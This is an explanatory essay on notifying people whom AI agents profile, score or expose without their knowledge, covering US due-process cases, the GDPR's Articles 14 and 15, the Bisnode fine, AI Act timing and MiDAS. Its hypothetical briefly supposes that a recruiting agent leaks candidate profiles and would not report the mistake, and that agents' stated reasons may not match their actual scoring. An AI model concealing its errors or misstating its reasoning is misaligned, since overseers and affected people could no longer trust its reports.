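# Notifying People Affected by AI Systems They Do Not Use

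## What does it mean to notify someone who does not use the AI system?

A notice is a message that tells a person about something that affects them. Courts send notices to defendants, lenders send them to applicants they have turned down, and hospitals send them to patients whose files a hacker copied. The question of notice also arises for people who never chose to deal with an AI system. The system can look them up, write to them, rate them or lose their data while acting on someone else's instructions, and they may never find out.

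Suppose a recruiter at a logistics company asks an AI agent to find candidates for a payroll manager job. The agent searches the web and compiles a profile of Joan Pell, a payroll clerk: her past jobs, some posts from an old forum, and a bankruptcy that belongs to a different Joan Pell. It then emails her under the recruiter's name to ask whether she would consider a move, and she replies that she would. The agent scores her 41 out of 100, and because the company interviews only people above 60, she hears nothing more. Four months later, during another task, the same agent attaches the whole folder of profiles to a message to an outside supplier. Pell knows about only one of these four events, the email, and she believes a person wrote it.

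Pell is a non-user, a person whom an AI system affects but who neither operates it nor asked it to act. The recruiter is the user. The logistics company is the deployer, the organisation or person that puts an AI system to use, while the developer is the one that built it. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through tools such as a browser, email or code, with little step-by-step approval. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, contrasts language models that produce content on request with agents, which take a goal, make a plan and act on it. LinkedIn and other companies have introduced AI hiring assistants. Notice here means a message telling a person that a system has acted, is acting or will act on or about them.

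More obedient agents would not solve Pell's problem, because the recruiter's agent may already have done just what the recruiter wanted in the first three stages. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has traditionally focused on one agent serving one person. Kolt objects that this focus leaves out harm to third parties. Unlike a customer, Pell has no account, settings page or contract with anyone involved, and she was never shown a screen where a privacy policy could have appeared.

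### What a notice has to settle

Anyone who wanted to notify Pell would have to decide when. A message before the search would let her object, but it could include little about what the agent was going to find. A message during the email exchange takes almost no extra effort, since the agent is already writing to her. A message after the score can be exact, but the interviews may be over by then.

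Notice can be push, meaning the person receives it without asking, or pull, meaning she has to ask for it or look for it. A right to request one's file is pull notice, and it does little for Pell, who doesn't know the file exists. Notice can also be individual or public. A statement on the company's website that it screens candidates with AI is public notice, but Pell would have to come across it.

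It is hard to decide who should send the notice. The developer may hold technical logs but does not know who Pell is or why the company was interested in her. The deployer can find out both but has reasons not to tell her. The recruiter may not know what the agent did at each step. The agent has her address when it acts, but its notices are only as reliable as the agent itself. An agent that mails a folder of profiles to a supplier by mistake, for example, is unlikely to report the mistake.

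Notifying someone also means telling them what the system did, who is responsible, and what they can do about it. A company that writes "We use automated tools in recruitment" has told the applicant almost none of this. It would cover all three points by writing, "Our agent scored you 41, partly because of a bankruptcy in 2019; write to this address by the 14th if that is wrong."

### Five purposes

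How to settle these choices depends on what the notice is for, and people who call for notice often have different things in mind.

| Purpose | When the notice has to come | What it has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Self-protection | Before the harm, or soon enough to limit it | The danger, and a step the person can take |
| Correcting errors | Once the record exists, ideally before anyone relies on it | The data themselves and their source |
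| Contesting a decision | Before the decision is final | The decision, its grounds, and where and by when to object |
| Deterring misuse | At any time, if the deployer knows beforehand that it will come | Who did what, in a form that someone will check |
| Respect for the person | As early as possible, even if she can do nothing | A plain account of what happened and who answers for it |

In Pell's case, a notice could serve one of these purposes without serving the others. Suppose the company writes to her after the leak and advises her to watch for fraud. That may protect her, but it comes four months too late for her to contest the score, and if the letter mentions only "employment-related data", she won't learn about the bankruptcy either. Suppose instead that she gets her score on the day of the decision, without the profile. She can then protest, but she won't know what to object to.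 Correcting the data is also different from contesting the score. The company could delete the bankruptcy and still reject her, and she might have a good objection to a score based on accurate data, for example because it penalizes people for two years spent caring for a parent.

Deterrence differs from the other interests in the table because it works by influencing the company. A recruiter who expects every candidate to see her own profile may hesitate to use the forum posts. This can work even if Pell reads nothing, as long as some candidates do read and complain. A yearly public count of the people profiled might even deter the company without any message to Pell, but it would not serve her other four interests.

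The law scholar Ryan Calo makes a similar distinction in *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy and Elsewhere* (2011), a short post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. In the United States, police could obtain email more than 180 days old with only a subpoena, a demand for evidence. The law could respond with three kinds of notice, each serving a purpose the others don't. It could require a warning to users before their email reaches that age, so that they can protect themselves. It could have someone notify the target of a subpoena, who could then contest it. Or it could make police and companies report how many subpoenas there are, so that the public can watch the whole practice.

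### Where the idea comes from

In American law, the duty to notify rests partly on a constitutional ruling, the Supreme Court's *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950). New York allowed trust companies to save costs by pooling small trusts into one fund. Central Hanover's fund held 113 trusts worth nearly three million dollars, and in 1947 the company asked a court to approve its accounts. Approval would end every beneficiary's right to complain of mismanagement during the period the accounts covered. The company told the beneficiaries about the case through a notice in a local newspaper, which ran for four weeks and named none of them.

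The Court found newspaper notice inadequate for beneficiaries whose addresses the company had on its books. Notice must be "reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances, to apprise interested parties" of the case and must give them a chance to object. A "mere gesture" is not enough; the sender has to use means that someone who really wanted to inform the absent person might choose. The company therefore had to send known beneficiaries at least an ordinary letter. The newspaper was enough for people it could not trace with due diligence, since nothing practicable was much more likely to reach them. The company had mailed known beneficiaries the relevant parts of the statute when their trusts joined the fund, but the Court treated this only as evidence that it could afford the postage. In a later case, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same test to Kentucky tenants and held that the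 state had issued final eviction orders against them without adequate notice.

*Mullane* governs official proceedings that can take away a person's property, so it puts no duty on a logistics company, but its standard fits Pell's case rather well. The agent has her address, because it wrote to her, and a statement on the company's careers page is like the newspaper notice in *Mullane*. The Court also explained that owners of ships and houses need less help because they usually find out when their property is seized. A web search takes nothing from Pell that she would notice was gone. The beneficiaries would normally have relied on their trustee to warn them, but the trustee had its own accounts to defend, and the deployer is in much the same position.

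The Court accepted that some letters would go astray because the beneficiaries shared an interest, so one successful objection would help them all. That reasoning applies to a scoring rule that treats every candidate unfairly, but it applies poorly to an error about one candidate. Joan Pell is best placed to spot the error involving the other woman's bankruptcy, and if her letter goes astray, nobody else's objection will fix it.

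The other root is a government report. In 1973 a committee advising the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), with Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation in the chair, published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. The committee concluded that computers were making it much easier for record systems to affect people than for people to affect record systems. It proposed a legal code on five principles, now known as fair information principles:

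- There must be no systems of personal records "whose very existence is secret".
- People must have a way to find out what a record says about them and how others use it.
- They must have a way to stop information gathered for one purpose from serving another without their consent.
- They must have a way to correct or amend the record.
- Organisations that hold or use such records must make sure the data are reliable for their intended use, and take precautions against misuse.

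The committee also worked out the machinery. Every organisation would publish a yearly description of its system, including the number and kinds of people on file, the types of sources, all uses of the data, and the name of a responsible person. Before starting a new system it would have to give public notice early enough for the people it might affect to comment. It would log every access, and tell people on request who had used their data. Most of this is public notice or pull. Individual push comes in chiefly at two points: when the organisation asks someone for data, and when a third party demands data through legal process, which the organisation could not satisfy until it had notified the person. Pell gave the company no data for its file, so she would still have had to guess that the file existed. (European data protection law has since gone further, with duties to tell people whose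 data came from elsewhere.)

The committee knew about this gap. In *Safeguards for Privacy*, the chapter that sets out its reasons, it wrote that people may never discover that information in a record caused their trouble with an institution. It pointed to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires that a person receive an adverse action notice when a report from a consumer-reporting agency leads to a refusal of credit, insurance or employment.

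The same chapter contains an early argument that notice is a form of respect. The committee thought neither the person nor the organisation should decide alone what goes into a record. Both have a stake in it, a condition the committee called "mutuality", so the person has a right to take part in decisions about its content and use. This argument assumes a relationship in which both sides want the record to exist, such as that of a bank and its customer. The committee listed intelligence files as an exception, and Pell's profile seems closer to those than to a bank's records. The appeal to shared purposes is therefore weaker in her case, but her claim to know is hardly weakened, since she got nothing in exchange for the file.

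### The doubt about disclosure

According to Calo's *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)* (2012), the US Federal Trade Commission relied almost entirely on notice when it applied principles of this kind to websites. This led to the privacy policy, which few people read and even fewer understand.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* that this is how such rules normally turn out. They found several hundred disclosure mandates in the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, surveyed the empirical studies, and concluded that the technique "chronically fails". It succeeds only if lawmakers pick the right information, the disclosing party conveys it properly, and the recipient notices, understands and uses it, and each of these steps is unlikely. The mandates can also drive out better regulation. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You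 Wanted to Know*, a summary of the book the two later wrote, said more bluntly that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

The argument is narrower than that sentence. Ben-Shahar and Schneider attack standard, pre-packaged information that one party must give another to help them choose wisely, and they explicitly do not claim that information never helps. A message telling Pell that a particular company gave her a particular score reports a single event rather than helping her choose a loan or a surgeon, and she has good reason to open it. The objection also barely applies to notice given as a form of respect, since that purpose does not depend on better decisions.

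Some of the usual problems with notices also apply to a person who does not use the system. If agents come to look people up as casually as people now search the web, she could receive so many notices that she stops opening them. A company that has sent its notice may treat the matter as closed, which reduces the pressure to ask whether it should be scoring strangers at all. Senders can also weaken a message they dislike. In a 2011 draft of his article, Calo mentions a New York sandwich shop that had to display its hygiene grade, a B, and reportedly used it as the first letter of "Best restaurant in town".

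Calo accepts most of the evidence against privacy policies. He and a colleague once tried to compare long and short policies but had to give up because no participant clicked on either. But he argues that critics have tested one kind of notice and rejected the others along with it. The 2011 draft calls the underlying mistake "selection error," in which lawmakers require the wrong form of notice for the job and its failure then counts against notice in general.

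Calo is most interested in what he calls "visceral" notice, which informs people through experience instead of text. Regulators who worried that pedestrians could not hear electric cars considered an artificial engine noise instead of signs. Lawmakers in Japan and the United States proposed that phone cameras make a shutter sound. The shutter sound notifies a non-user, because the person in the picture has not bought the phone or agreed to anything, but she hears the click and can turn away or object. Calo suggests that such cues may not lose their effect with repetition as messages do. He cites an experiment with coffee sold on the honour system, in which a picture of eyes affected payment as much in week nine as in week two. The experiment measured what people paid, though, so it is weak evidence about what they understood. A related technique is to show people their own data instead of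 only describing it in a policy. Pell, for example, would be sent the profile, with the bankruptcy in it.

The shutter sound works because the person being photographed is close enough to hear it. An agent reading Pell's old forum posts makes no sound she could hear, and she is not looking at any screen the company controls. Calo's designs therefore suit the second stage of her case, where the agent writes to her, much better than the other three, where somebody would first have to find an address for her and send a notice to it. Calo does not recommend a particular remedy for online privacy. He argues only that it is too early to abandon notice, and he asks for more research.

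Other defenders go further. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* accuses Ben-Shahar and Schneider of overreaching and of ignoring many situations in which mandatory disclosure seems to work. *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* makes the more political argument that people need more information as data practices grow more complex, and that it would be imprudent to discard the tools available when stricter American privacy laws may never pass. But if Ben-Shahar and Schneider are right that disclosure drives out better regulation, keeping those tools may be part of the reason stricter laws do not pass.

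## When must people be told without asking?

European law imposes a broad duty to tell people about data collected without their involvement, under Article 14 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation or GDPR. The duty falls on the controller, whoever decides why and how the data are used, and protects the data subject, the person the data are about. In Joan Pell's case, the controller is the logistics company. If the GDPR applied to it, the company would have had to write to her about the profile even if she never asked.

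### What Article 14 requires

The notice must identify the controller and state how to reach it, why it wants the data and on what legal basis, which categories of data it holds, who will receive them, and whether they will leave the EU. It must also state how long the controller will keep the data, where they came from, and the person's rights to see, correct or erase them, to object, and to complain to a regulator. If the controller makes automated decisions with serious effects, it must also give "meaningful information about the logic involved".

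A lawyer's guide, *Information to Be Provided Where Personal Data Have Not Been Obtained*, points out that the categories and source of the data are not on the parallel list for data that people provide themselves. Unlike someone who fills in a form, Pell doesn't know what information was given.

But the controller only has to name categories. Pell might read that the company holds "employment history, public posts and insolvency records" taken from public websites, but not that it thinks she went bankrupt in 2019. To find that out, she would have to make an access request, a legal demand to see the data themselves. Article 14 does not require the company to send her the score of 41 either. Since the score more or less determines who gets an interview, the notice would probably have to explain how the scoring works. If a recruiter read every profile and sometimes overrode the agent, the company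 could argue that it did not have to explain the scoring.

Article 14 sets three deadlines. In general, the controller must notify the person within a reasonable period after obtaining the data, and within one month at most. If it will use the data to communicate with the person, it must give notice by the time of its first message to them. If it plans to pass the data to someone else, it must give notice by the time it first discloses the data. Under European regulators' guidelines on transparency, the one-month limit applies in all three situations, so a company that delays its first message must still give notice within the month.

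Suppose that a recruiter's agent profiles 2,000 candidates from public pages and writes to 50 of them:

| Date in 2026 | What happens | Who must have the notice by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October | The agent collects data on 2,000 people | Nobody yet |
| 12 October | The agent writes to 50 of them | Those 50, in the first message at the latest |
| 19 October | The recruiter sends 120 profiles, including those of the 50, to an outside assessment firm | The other 70 |
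| 5 November | One month has passed since collection | The remaining 1,880 |

The company is most likely to forget the 1,880 people it has no other reason to write to, and they will never find out any other way. A month may also be too long to wait. What counts as a "reasonable period" depends on the circumstances, and an agent that can write 50 personal emails in an afternoon could send 1,880 standard ones the same day.

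If the company later wants to use the profiles for something else, such as selling training courses, it has to tell people about the new purpose before it starts. Article 14 does not specifically address cases where the agent reads a page, scores the person and deletes everything within minutes. The company obtained the data, so on a plain reading it has a duty to tell the person, but by the one-month deadline it may no longer know whom to tell. Agents make such brief use easy, and the drafters seem to have had stored files in mind.

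### The exceptions

Article 14(5) lists four exceptions, and each applies only as far as its reason goes.

The controller need not repeat information the person already has. A candidate who got the full notice from the same company last week doesn't need another one for the same search. The duty to notify also doesn't apply where EU or national law expressly provides for obtaining or disclosing the data and protects the person's interests, as when a tax office receives wage data from employers. Professional secrecy is another exception, so a lawyer who hears about the other side from a client doesn't have to notify them.

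Most arguments are about the remaining exception, in Article 14(5)(b). It applies where giving the information is impossible or would take "disproportionate effort", in particular for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics. It also applies where telling the person would defeat or seriously impair the purpose of the processing, for example when a company investigates a supplier it suspects of fraud. The controller must then protect people in other ways, including by making the information public. Telling candidates that a company is considering them does not usually defeat the purpose of recruitment, so Pell's company would have to argue that telling them would take disproportionate effort.

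### Personal and household use

Now suppose a man who is meeting Pell for dinner asks his own agent to look her up. The agent may read the same forum posts and make the same mistake about the bankruptcy. He doesn't have to notify her, because Article 2 of the GDPR excludes processing by an individual "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". He therefore doesn't need any of the exceptions in Article 14.

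The Court of Justice of the European Union has kept this exemption narrow. In the Lindqvist case, whose facts legalguide.ie reproduces, Swedish prosecutors charged a woman for putting personal data about her fellow parish volunteers on her website. The Court held in 2003 that the exemption didn't cover her, because she had published the data to an indefinite number of people. In 2014 it reached the same conclusion about a man whose home security camera also filmed the public street. So the exemption covers the man in the example while he keeps the agent's summary to himself or shows it to a friend. He probably loses it if he posts the summary on a public page that rates dates, and he certainly loses it if he is also vetting Pell as a tenant for a flat he lets commercially.

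The exemption covers him but not the company that runs the agent. According to a recital in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, the regulation still applies to those who provide the means of processing data for personal purposes. If the company only carries out his instructions, it is a processor, and Article 14 places no duty on processors. If it keeps what the agent found about Pell to improve its product, it becomes a controller because it is pursuing its own purpose. It must then notify her unless an exception applies.

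The two searches may turn up the same facts, and the private one could well be more dangerous to her. The legal difference between them is the capacity in which the searcher acts, which Pell cannot observe from outside.

### Bisnode and "disproportionate effort"

The best test of the effort exception is a Polish case about Bisnode, a data broker that is now part of Dun & Bradstreet. Bisnode copied data from public business registers into a commercial database. Many of the people in it were sole traders, such as plumbers, lawyers and doctors, whose business address is often their home. *Decision ZSPR.421.3.2018* (2019), by the Polish data protection authority (UODO), describes how the company handled notice. In April 2018 it sent 902,837 emails to the addresses it had, informing 682,439 people. It did not notify the other 6,671,368 individually, but put a full notice on its website.

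The company had postal addresses for 6,490,226 of those people and only mobile numbers for the other 181,142. It calculated that registered letters would cost over PLN 33.7 million, which is PLN 5.20 each. Its revenue in 2018 was PLN 34.8 million. Kowalczuk-Pakula, in *A million PLN fine for GDPR*, put the cost at 97% of turnover. That seems clearly disproportionate.

UODO rejected the argument and fined the company PLN 943,470, about €220,000. It ruled that a website notice was not enough when the company held people's addresses. The regulator added that the company did not have to use registered post, but did have to be able to prove that it had informed people. But the IAPP's *Polish DPA's first fine*, a critical commentary from the privacy professionals' association, estimated that ordinary letters would still have cost 70 to 80% as much as registered post. That is at least PLN 23.6 million,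 or about two thirds of a year's revenue.

The regulator did accept the excuse for company directors and shareholders. They appear in a register without contact details, so Bisnode would have had to search for those details elsewhere, which could be a disproportionate effort. CMS's *First fine for GDPR infringement in Poland* reasonably concluded that having the contact details mattered much more than the cost of using them.

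The case also offers rare evidence of what people do with such a notice. EDPB's *First fine imposed by the President of the Personal Data Protection Office* (2019), a press release from the Polish regulator on the European Data Protection Board's website, reports that more than 12,000 people who got the notice objected to the processing. That is about 1.8% of the 682,439 people cited in the decision itself. The press release instead says "about 90,000" people got the notice, which would make the rate 13%, remarkably high for a privacy notice, but that figure may be a slip for the roughly 900,000 emails.

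The lower rate is safer to use. At PLN 5.20 a letter, it implies about PLN 300 of postage for each objection, against about PLN 39 at the higher rate. Both figures assume that people respond to letters as they do to emails. Neither counts people who read the notice and were content, or who used it to correct an error. Even so, the 12,000 objections are evidence that people read notices, even about a company most of them had probably never dealt with.

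The case then went through two courts. In December 2019 the first, the regional administrative court in Warsaw, upheld the duty towards people who were trading or had suspended their business. It annulled the order concerning former traders because the regulator had not established whether the company could reach them at old addresses. It also annulled the fine, which had been set partly by the number of people affected. UODO's *The Supreme Administrative Court upheld the decision* (2023) describes a problem for the company in this ruling: a broker that pleads out-of-date addresses is admitting that it may hold inaccurate data, which is a separate issue under the GDPR.

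In September 2023, Poland's highest administrative court, the Naczelny Sąd Administracyjny, dismissed Bisnode's appeal in *III OSK 2538/21* (2023). The judges noted that the examples in Article 14(5)(b) are archives, research and statistics, all of which serve the public. Going further than the regulator, they concluded that the exception does not cover commercial data processing, however much notice would cost. Otherwise a small firm would have to inform everyone while a firm with millions of files would be exempt, leaving people in the largest databases with the least protection.

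The company had argued that whether the effort of informing people is disproportionate depends on the harm they suffer from not knowing. The court answered that failing to inform them already harms their rights.

The paradox about small and large firms is a good argument, but the court's reading is more absolute than the GDPR supports. The examples follow the words "in particular", which normally introduce an open list. According to a recital, the number of data subjects, the age of the data and the safeguards should also be taken into account. British law has since put these factors into an operative provision on research, in *Chapter III Rights of the data subject*, so the number of people now helps decide whether effort is disproportionate. The Polish judges refused to refer the question to the Court of Justice, so their answer does not bind other countries.

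For the recruiter with 2,000 profiles, cost is a poor excuse on either view, because emails are nearly free and the agent can write them. The company's better excuse is that it has no address for some of the 1,880. But that excuse gives companies an odd incentive to tell their agents not to collect contact details. Having the agent find everyone's address would not clearly be better, because it would collect still more data about people who never asked for that. A Polish court used this reasoning in 2013 to excuse brokers from notifying company officers, according to the IAPP commentary. Where the public page offers a way to send a message, the company could use that without collecting anything new.

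Kowalczuk-Pakula listed recruitment agencies among the businesses the decision would affect. She also predicted that some brokers would restructure their services to become processors, which would leave the duty to notify with their clients. A vendor of hiring agents could do the same. The logistics company would then have to send 2,000 notices about a search it might think it had bought as a finished service.

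### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR duty concerns data. For systems it classifies as high-risk because of their use, the EU's AI Act adds duties about decisions. Annex III of the Act lists recruitment among these uses. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places agents that screen and rank candidates in this class. It advises providers to begin by listing everything the agent does outside the company's own systems, including whom it affects. Without this list, nobody could say who is entitled to a notice.

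Under Article 26(11), a deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must inform those people that they are subject to it. This push notice would reach Pell even if a recruiter made the final choice, but the provision does not specify whether it must include the score or the reasons, or when it must be given.

Article 86 provides some of the missing information on request. A person can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This applies if the decision has legal effects or affects her to a similar degree, and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. agentliability-eu.pages.dev's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that this right covers decisions in which a human took part, whereas the GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only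 fully automated ones. Article 86 does not cover AI used as a safety component in infrastructure such as roads and water supply.

Article 86 is of little use without Article 26(11), but the two no longer start on the same date. Both were due to apply from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, came into force on 27 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), it delays Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 26(11), until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. For AI in regulated products, such as machinery, those sections apply from 2 August 2028.

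Article 26 is in Section 3, which was postponed, so the duty to inform candidates does not apply yet. Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, so on paper the right to an explanation started in August 2026. But that right covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in Section 1, which was also postponed. A company could argue that Article 86 therefore covers no systems until December 2027. A candidate could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. Even if she is right, the AI Act does not require anyone to tell her about the system until December 2027, although she already has the right to ask about it.

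The delay may also exempt some systems beyond the new date. Under the Act's transitional rules, these duties apply to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the starting date. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that this cut-off has moved along with the deadlines. A hiring agent on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt until its maker significantly redesigns it. This gives makers a reason to leave old systems unchanged, though agents change often, so perhaps few will stay exempt.

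Other notice rules were not postponed in this way. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* reports that the Act's transparency rules now apply, including Article 50(1), which requires that people be informed when they are dealing with an AI system. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows one short grace period, which gave makers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark synthetic text, images and sound.

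The Omnibus on AI did not change Article 14 of the GDPR. The European Commission's companion proposal on data law, published in November 2025, would relax notice requirements mainly for people who give their data directly to a business and can be expected to know how the business uses it, which doesn't describe Pell.

The AI Act does even less about the man meeting Pell for dinner, because its definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. Not all business agents count as high-risk, either. An agent that compiles profiles of sales prospects may do much the same research as a hiring agent without falling under Annex III. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act does not adequately address the privacy risks of agents that carry personal data from one setting into another. For most people whom an agent looks up, Article 14 of the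 GDPR remains the main European protection.

### Regulators and agents

Data protection authorities have begun to explain how existing duties apply to agents. The UK Information Commissioner's Office published a report on agentic AI in January 2026, and the Spanish authority issued guidance in February. Both start from the position that an organisation stays responsible for the personal data its agent handles. The UK report also warns that agents make it harder to tell people what is happening to their data, because the data flows become more complicated.

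If the organisation is responsible, the one-month limit in Article 14 presumably starts when the agent obtains the data, even if no employee ever looks at them. A company that can't say which pages its agent read on a given day can't meet that deadline or name the source of the data.

British law goes further than Article 14 in one respect. Since a 2025 reform, a controller that makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means must give that person information about the decision and let them contest it and have a human review it. Such a notice would be more useful to Pell than a list of data categories.

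Enforcement has mostly depended on cases against single companies, such as Bisnode. For 2026, the European Data Protection Board chose the GDPR's transparency duties, including Article 14, as the subject of its yearly coordinated action, in which national authorities examine the same issue at the same time. The authorities can use it to check whether controllers send these notices at all, which is useful because people who never received a notice can't easily complain about it.

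### American states

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 14. Federal credit law requires adverse action notices, and some states have rules for automated decisions. These state rules differ on who must be told.

In Illinois, an amendment to the state's Human Rights Act has required employers since 1 January 2026 to give notice when they use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal. The statute uses the term "an employee" for the person notified, even though it also covers recruitment, and it leaves the details to the state's Department of Human Rights. An older Illinois law on video interviews is clearer. Before the interview, employers must tell applicants that AI will analyse the recording, explain how it works and get their consent. This is easy to do because the applicant is about to record an interview.

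Colorado's 2024 AI law sets out the fullest requirements. A company would have to tell people before an AI system played a substantial part in an important decision about them, such as one on a job or a loan. If the decision went against them, the company would also have to give the main reasons, the kinds and sources of data used, a chance to correct errors and, where feasible, an appeal to a human. All of this would have helped Pell. In 2025 the legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026, and it took up the law again in its 2026 session, so the 2024 text shows what such a notice could contain but may not match what Colorado employers must provide today.

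California's privacy regulator has adopted rules that require businesses to notify people before using automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring. The notice must explain the technology's purpose, how it works, and people's rights to opt out and to ask for more information. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover only technology that replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making. California's privacy law also excludes much publicly available information from its definition of personal information, so an agent that works only from public pages might fall outside the law. Under the GDPR, by contrast, Bisnode had to inform people even though all its data came from public registers.

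### MiDAS

An agency can also send a required notice without informing the person it affects. In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment insurance agency began using a system called MiDAS to find fraud in benefit claims. The software compared claimants' records with data from employers and flagged discrepancies, some in claims that were years old. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to the online account the person had once used to claim benefits.

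Many of these people had gone back to work long before and had no reason to log in. They had ten days to reply. If they didn't, the system treated their silence as grounds for finding fraud, and for a long period no employee reviewed the result. The agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds.

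The agency later reviewed about 22,000 findings that the system had made without human involvement, and it reversed 93% of them. In total, around 40,000 people were accused over roughly two years. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed victims to seek damages for violations of their right to due process, and the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case.

Claimants had received a notice, a deadline and a way to respond, so on paper they could contest the decision. Under the *Mullane* test, the question is whether someone who really wanted to reach these people would have used an account they had stopped opening. The agency was able to find their employers when it collected the money. To notify them, it could have checked when each person last logged in, treated an unanswered questionnaire as a sign that the message had not arrived, and sent a letter to a current address.

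## What can people learn by asking?

Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right of access. Without waiting for a notice, a person can ask any controller whether it is processing her data and, if so, get a copy. According to the EDPB (2025), the board of European data protection authorities, this lets people check whether their data are accurate and processed lawfully. It also makes it easier to have data corrected or erased.

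If the GDPR applied to the logistics company, Joan Pell could use an access request to get the profile itself, including the other woman's bankruptcy, and the score of 41, neither of which an Article 14 notice would give her.

### What a request must yield

The company would also have to give her much the same information as an Article 14 notice, including who has received the data and the logic behind any important decision it makes solely by automated means. It need only give her "any available information" about the data's source, and that may be very little if its agent keeps poor records.

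*The Right of Access*, a guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes processing as using data in any way. The GDPR's definition includes storage, so a profile that nobody has opened for months still counts. Pell can request her data without using a special form or giving reasons. *Right of access by the data subject*, ISW Legal's guide for businesses, says the response is usually free and due within one month. The controller can take two more months if the request is complex or if it has received many requests, but it must tell her about the extension within the first month.

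A controller can refuse a request, or charge for it, if it can prove that the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". It can also refuse if it shows that it can't tell which data belong to the person asking. It can hold back parts of the copy to protect other people or trade secrets, and national laws add exceptions, for example for criminal investigations. The hardest reply to deal with may be "we hold nothing on you", because Pell can't check it herself.

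### Names, dates and reasons

The Court of Justice has decided in three cases how much detail people can insist on.

In 2019 a man asked the Austrian postal company Österreichische Post, which passes personal data to business customers for marketing, who had received his data. It referred him to a website. After he sued, it told him that the recipients included advertisers, IT companies, charities and political parties, but it named none of them. Article 15 covers "recipients or categories of recipient", and the lower Austrian courts thought the company could choose which to disclose. In *Österreichische Post* (C-154/21), decided in January 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that the choice belongs to the person asking. If they ask for names, the company must give them unless it cannot identify the recipients or shows that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. People need the names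 to use their other rights, such as asking a recipient to erase their data. Pell could therefore learn which supplier received her profile by mistake, and ask the supplier what it did with it.

*Pankki S* (C-579/21), decided in June 2023, concerned people inside the organisation. A man who was both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank learned that colleagues had looked at his customer data several times in late 2013. In 2018, after losing his job there, he asked who had looked, when and why. The bank explained that one of his clients was owed money by someone with his surname and that it had wanted to rule out a conflict of interest, but it refused to name the employees. The Court held that he had a right to know when and why his data had been viewed, but normally not by whom. Employees acting on the bank's instructions are not "recipients", and they have data protection rights of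 their own. He could get their names only if he needed them to exercise his rights effectively, and even then the employees' interests would have to be considered.

An AI agent has no privacy to protect, so this reasoning would not stop a company from listing each time its agent opened Pell's file. But if each recruiter has a separate agent, naming the agent also identifies the recruiter. The Finnish customer had to ask for his log entries, whereas some organisations let people view such logs at any time.

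In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check found that she was not creditworthy. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had done the check, how it had reached that result. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

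The woman sent her request to the credit agency, not the phone company. In an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court had held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on the score. A vendor that scores job candidates for many employers could owe the candidates explanations on the same basis.

In Pell's case, a good explanation might be that without the bankruptcy she would have scored 66 and got an interview. But this comparison is harder to make for an agent than for a fixed formula. An agent built on a language model may give the same profile 41 on one run and 47 on the next, and the reasons it writes afterwards may not be the ones that produced the score. The company would have to score her profile many times, with and without the bankruptcy, and report the typical difference. That costs little, but it works only if the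 company has kept the profile and the instructions and can still run the same version of the model.

### Asking about AI systems

The deployer is the best place to ask. The right of access covers a folder of profiles as it would a paper dossier. It also covers the agent's notes and messages about Pell, if the company keeps them. The vendor that runs the agent is usually only a processor and can refer her to the deployer.

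Such referrals can fail to get people their data. In a case about Microsoft 365 Education, Microsoft referred an Austrian pupil's request to the school, which could see only a small part of the data. In October 2025 the Austrian authority found that Microsoft itself had violated the right of access. Pell would have even less recourse against the man who looks her up before dinner. He doesn't have to answer her because of the household exemption, and the company that runs his agent may not have to either.

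A chatbot company can fairly easily give users their own account data and conversations. Pell has no account, but she may appear in other people's chats. If a colleague pastes her emails into a chatbot, the record of that chat contains data about both of them. To answer her, the company would have to search everyone's conversations for her name, work out which Joan Pell each one means, and remove anything that exposes the user. A man could use the same kind of request to find out that his partner had asked a chatbot how to leave him safely. Under the GDPR, giving someone a copy of their data must not harm other people's rights, and a company need not collect extra data just to identify someone. Refusing a request like Pell's will often be lawful, and probably right.

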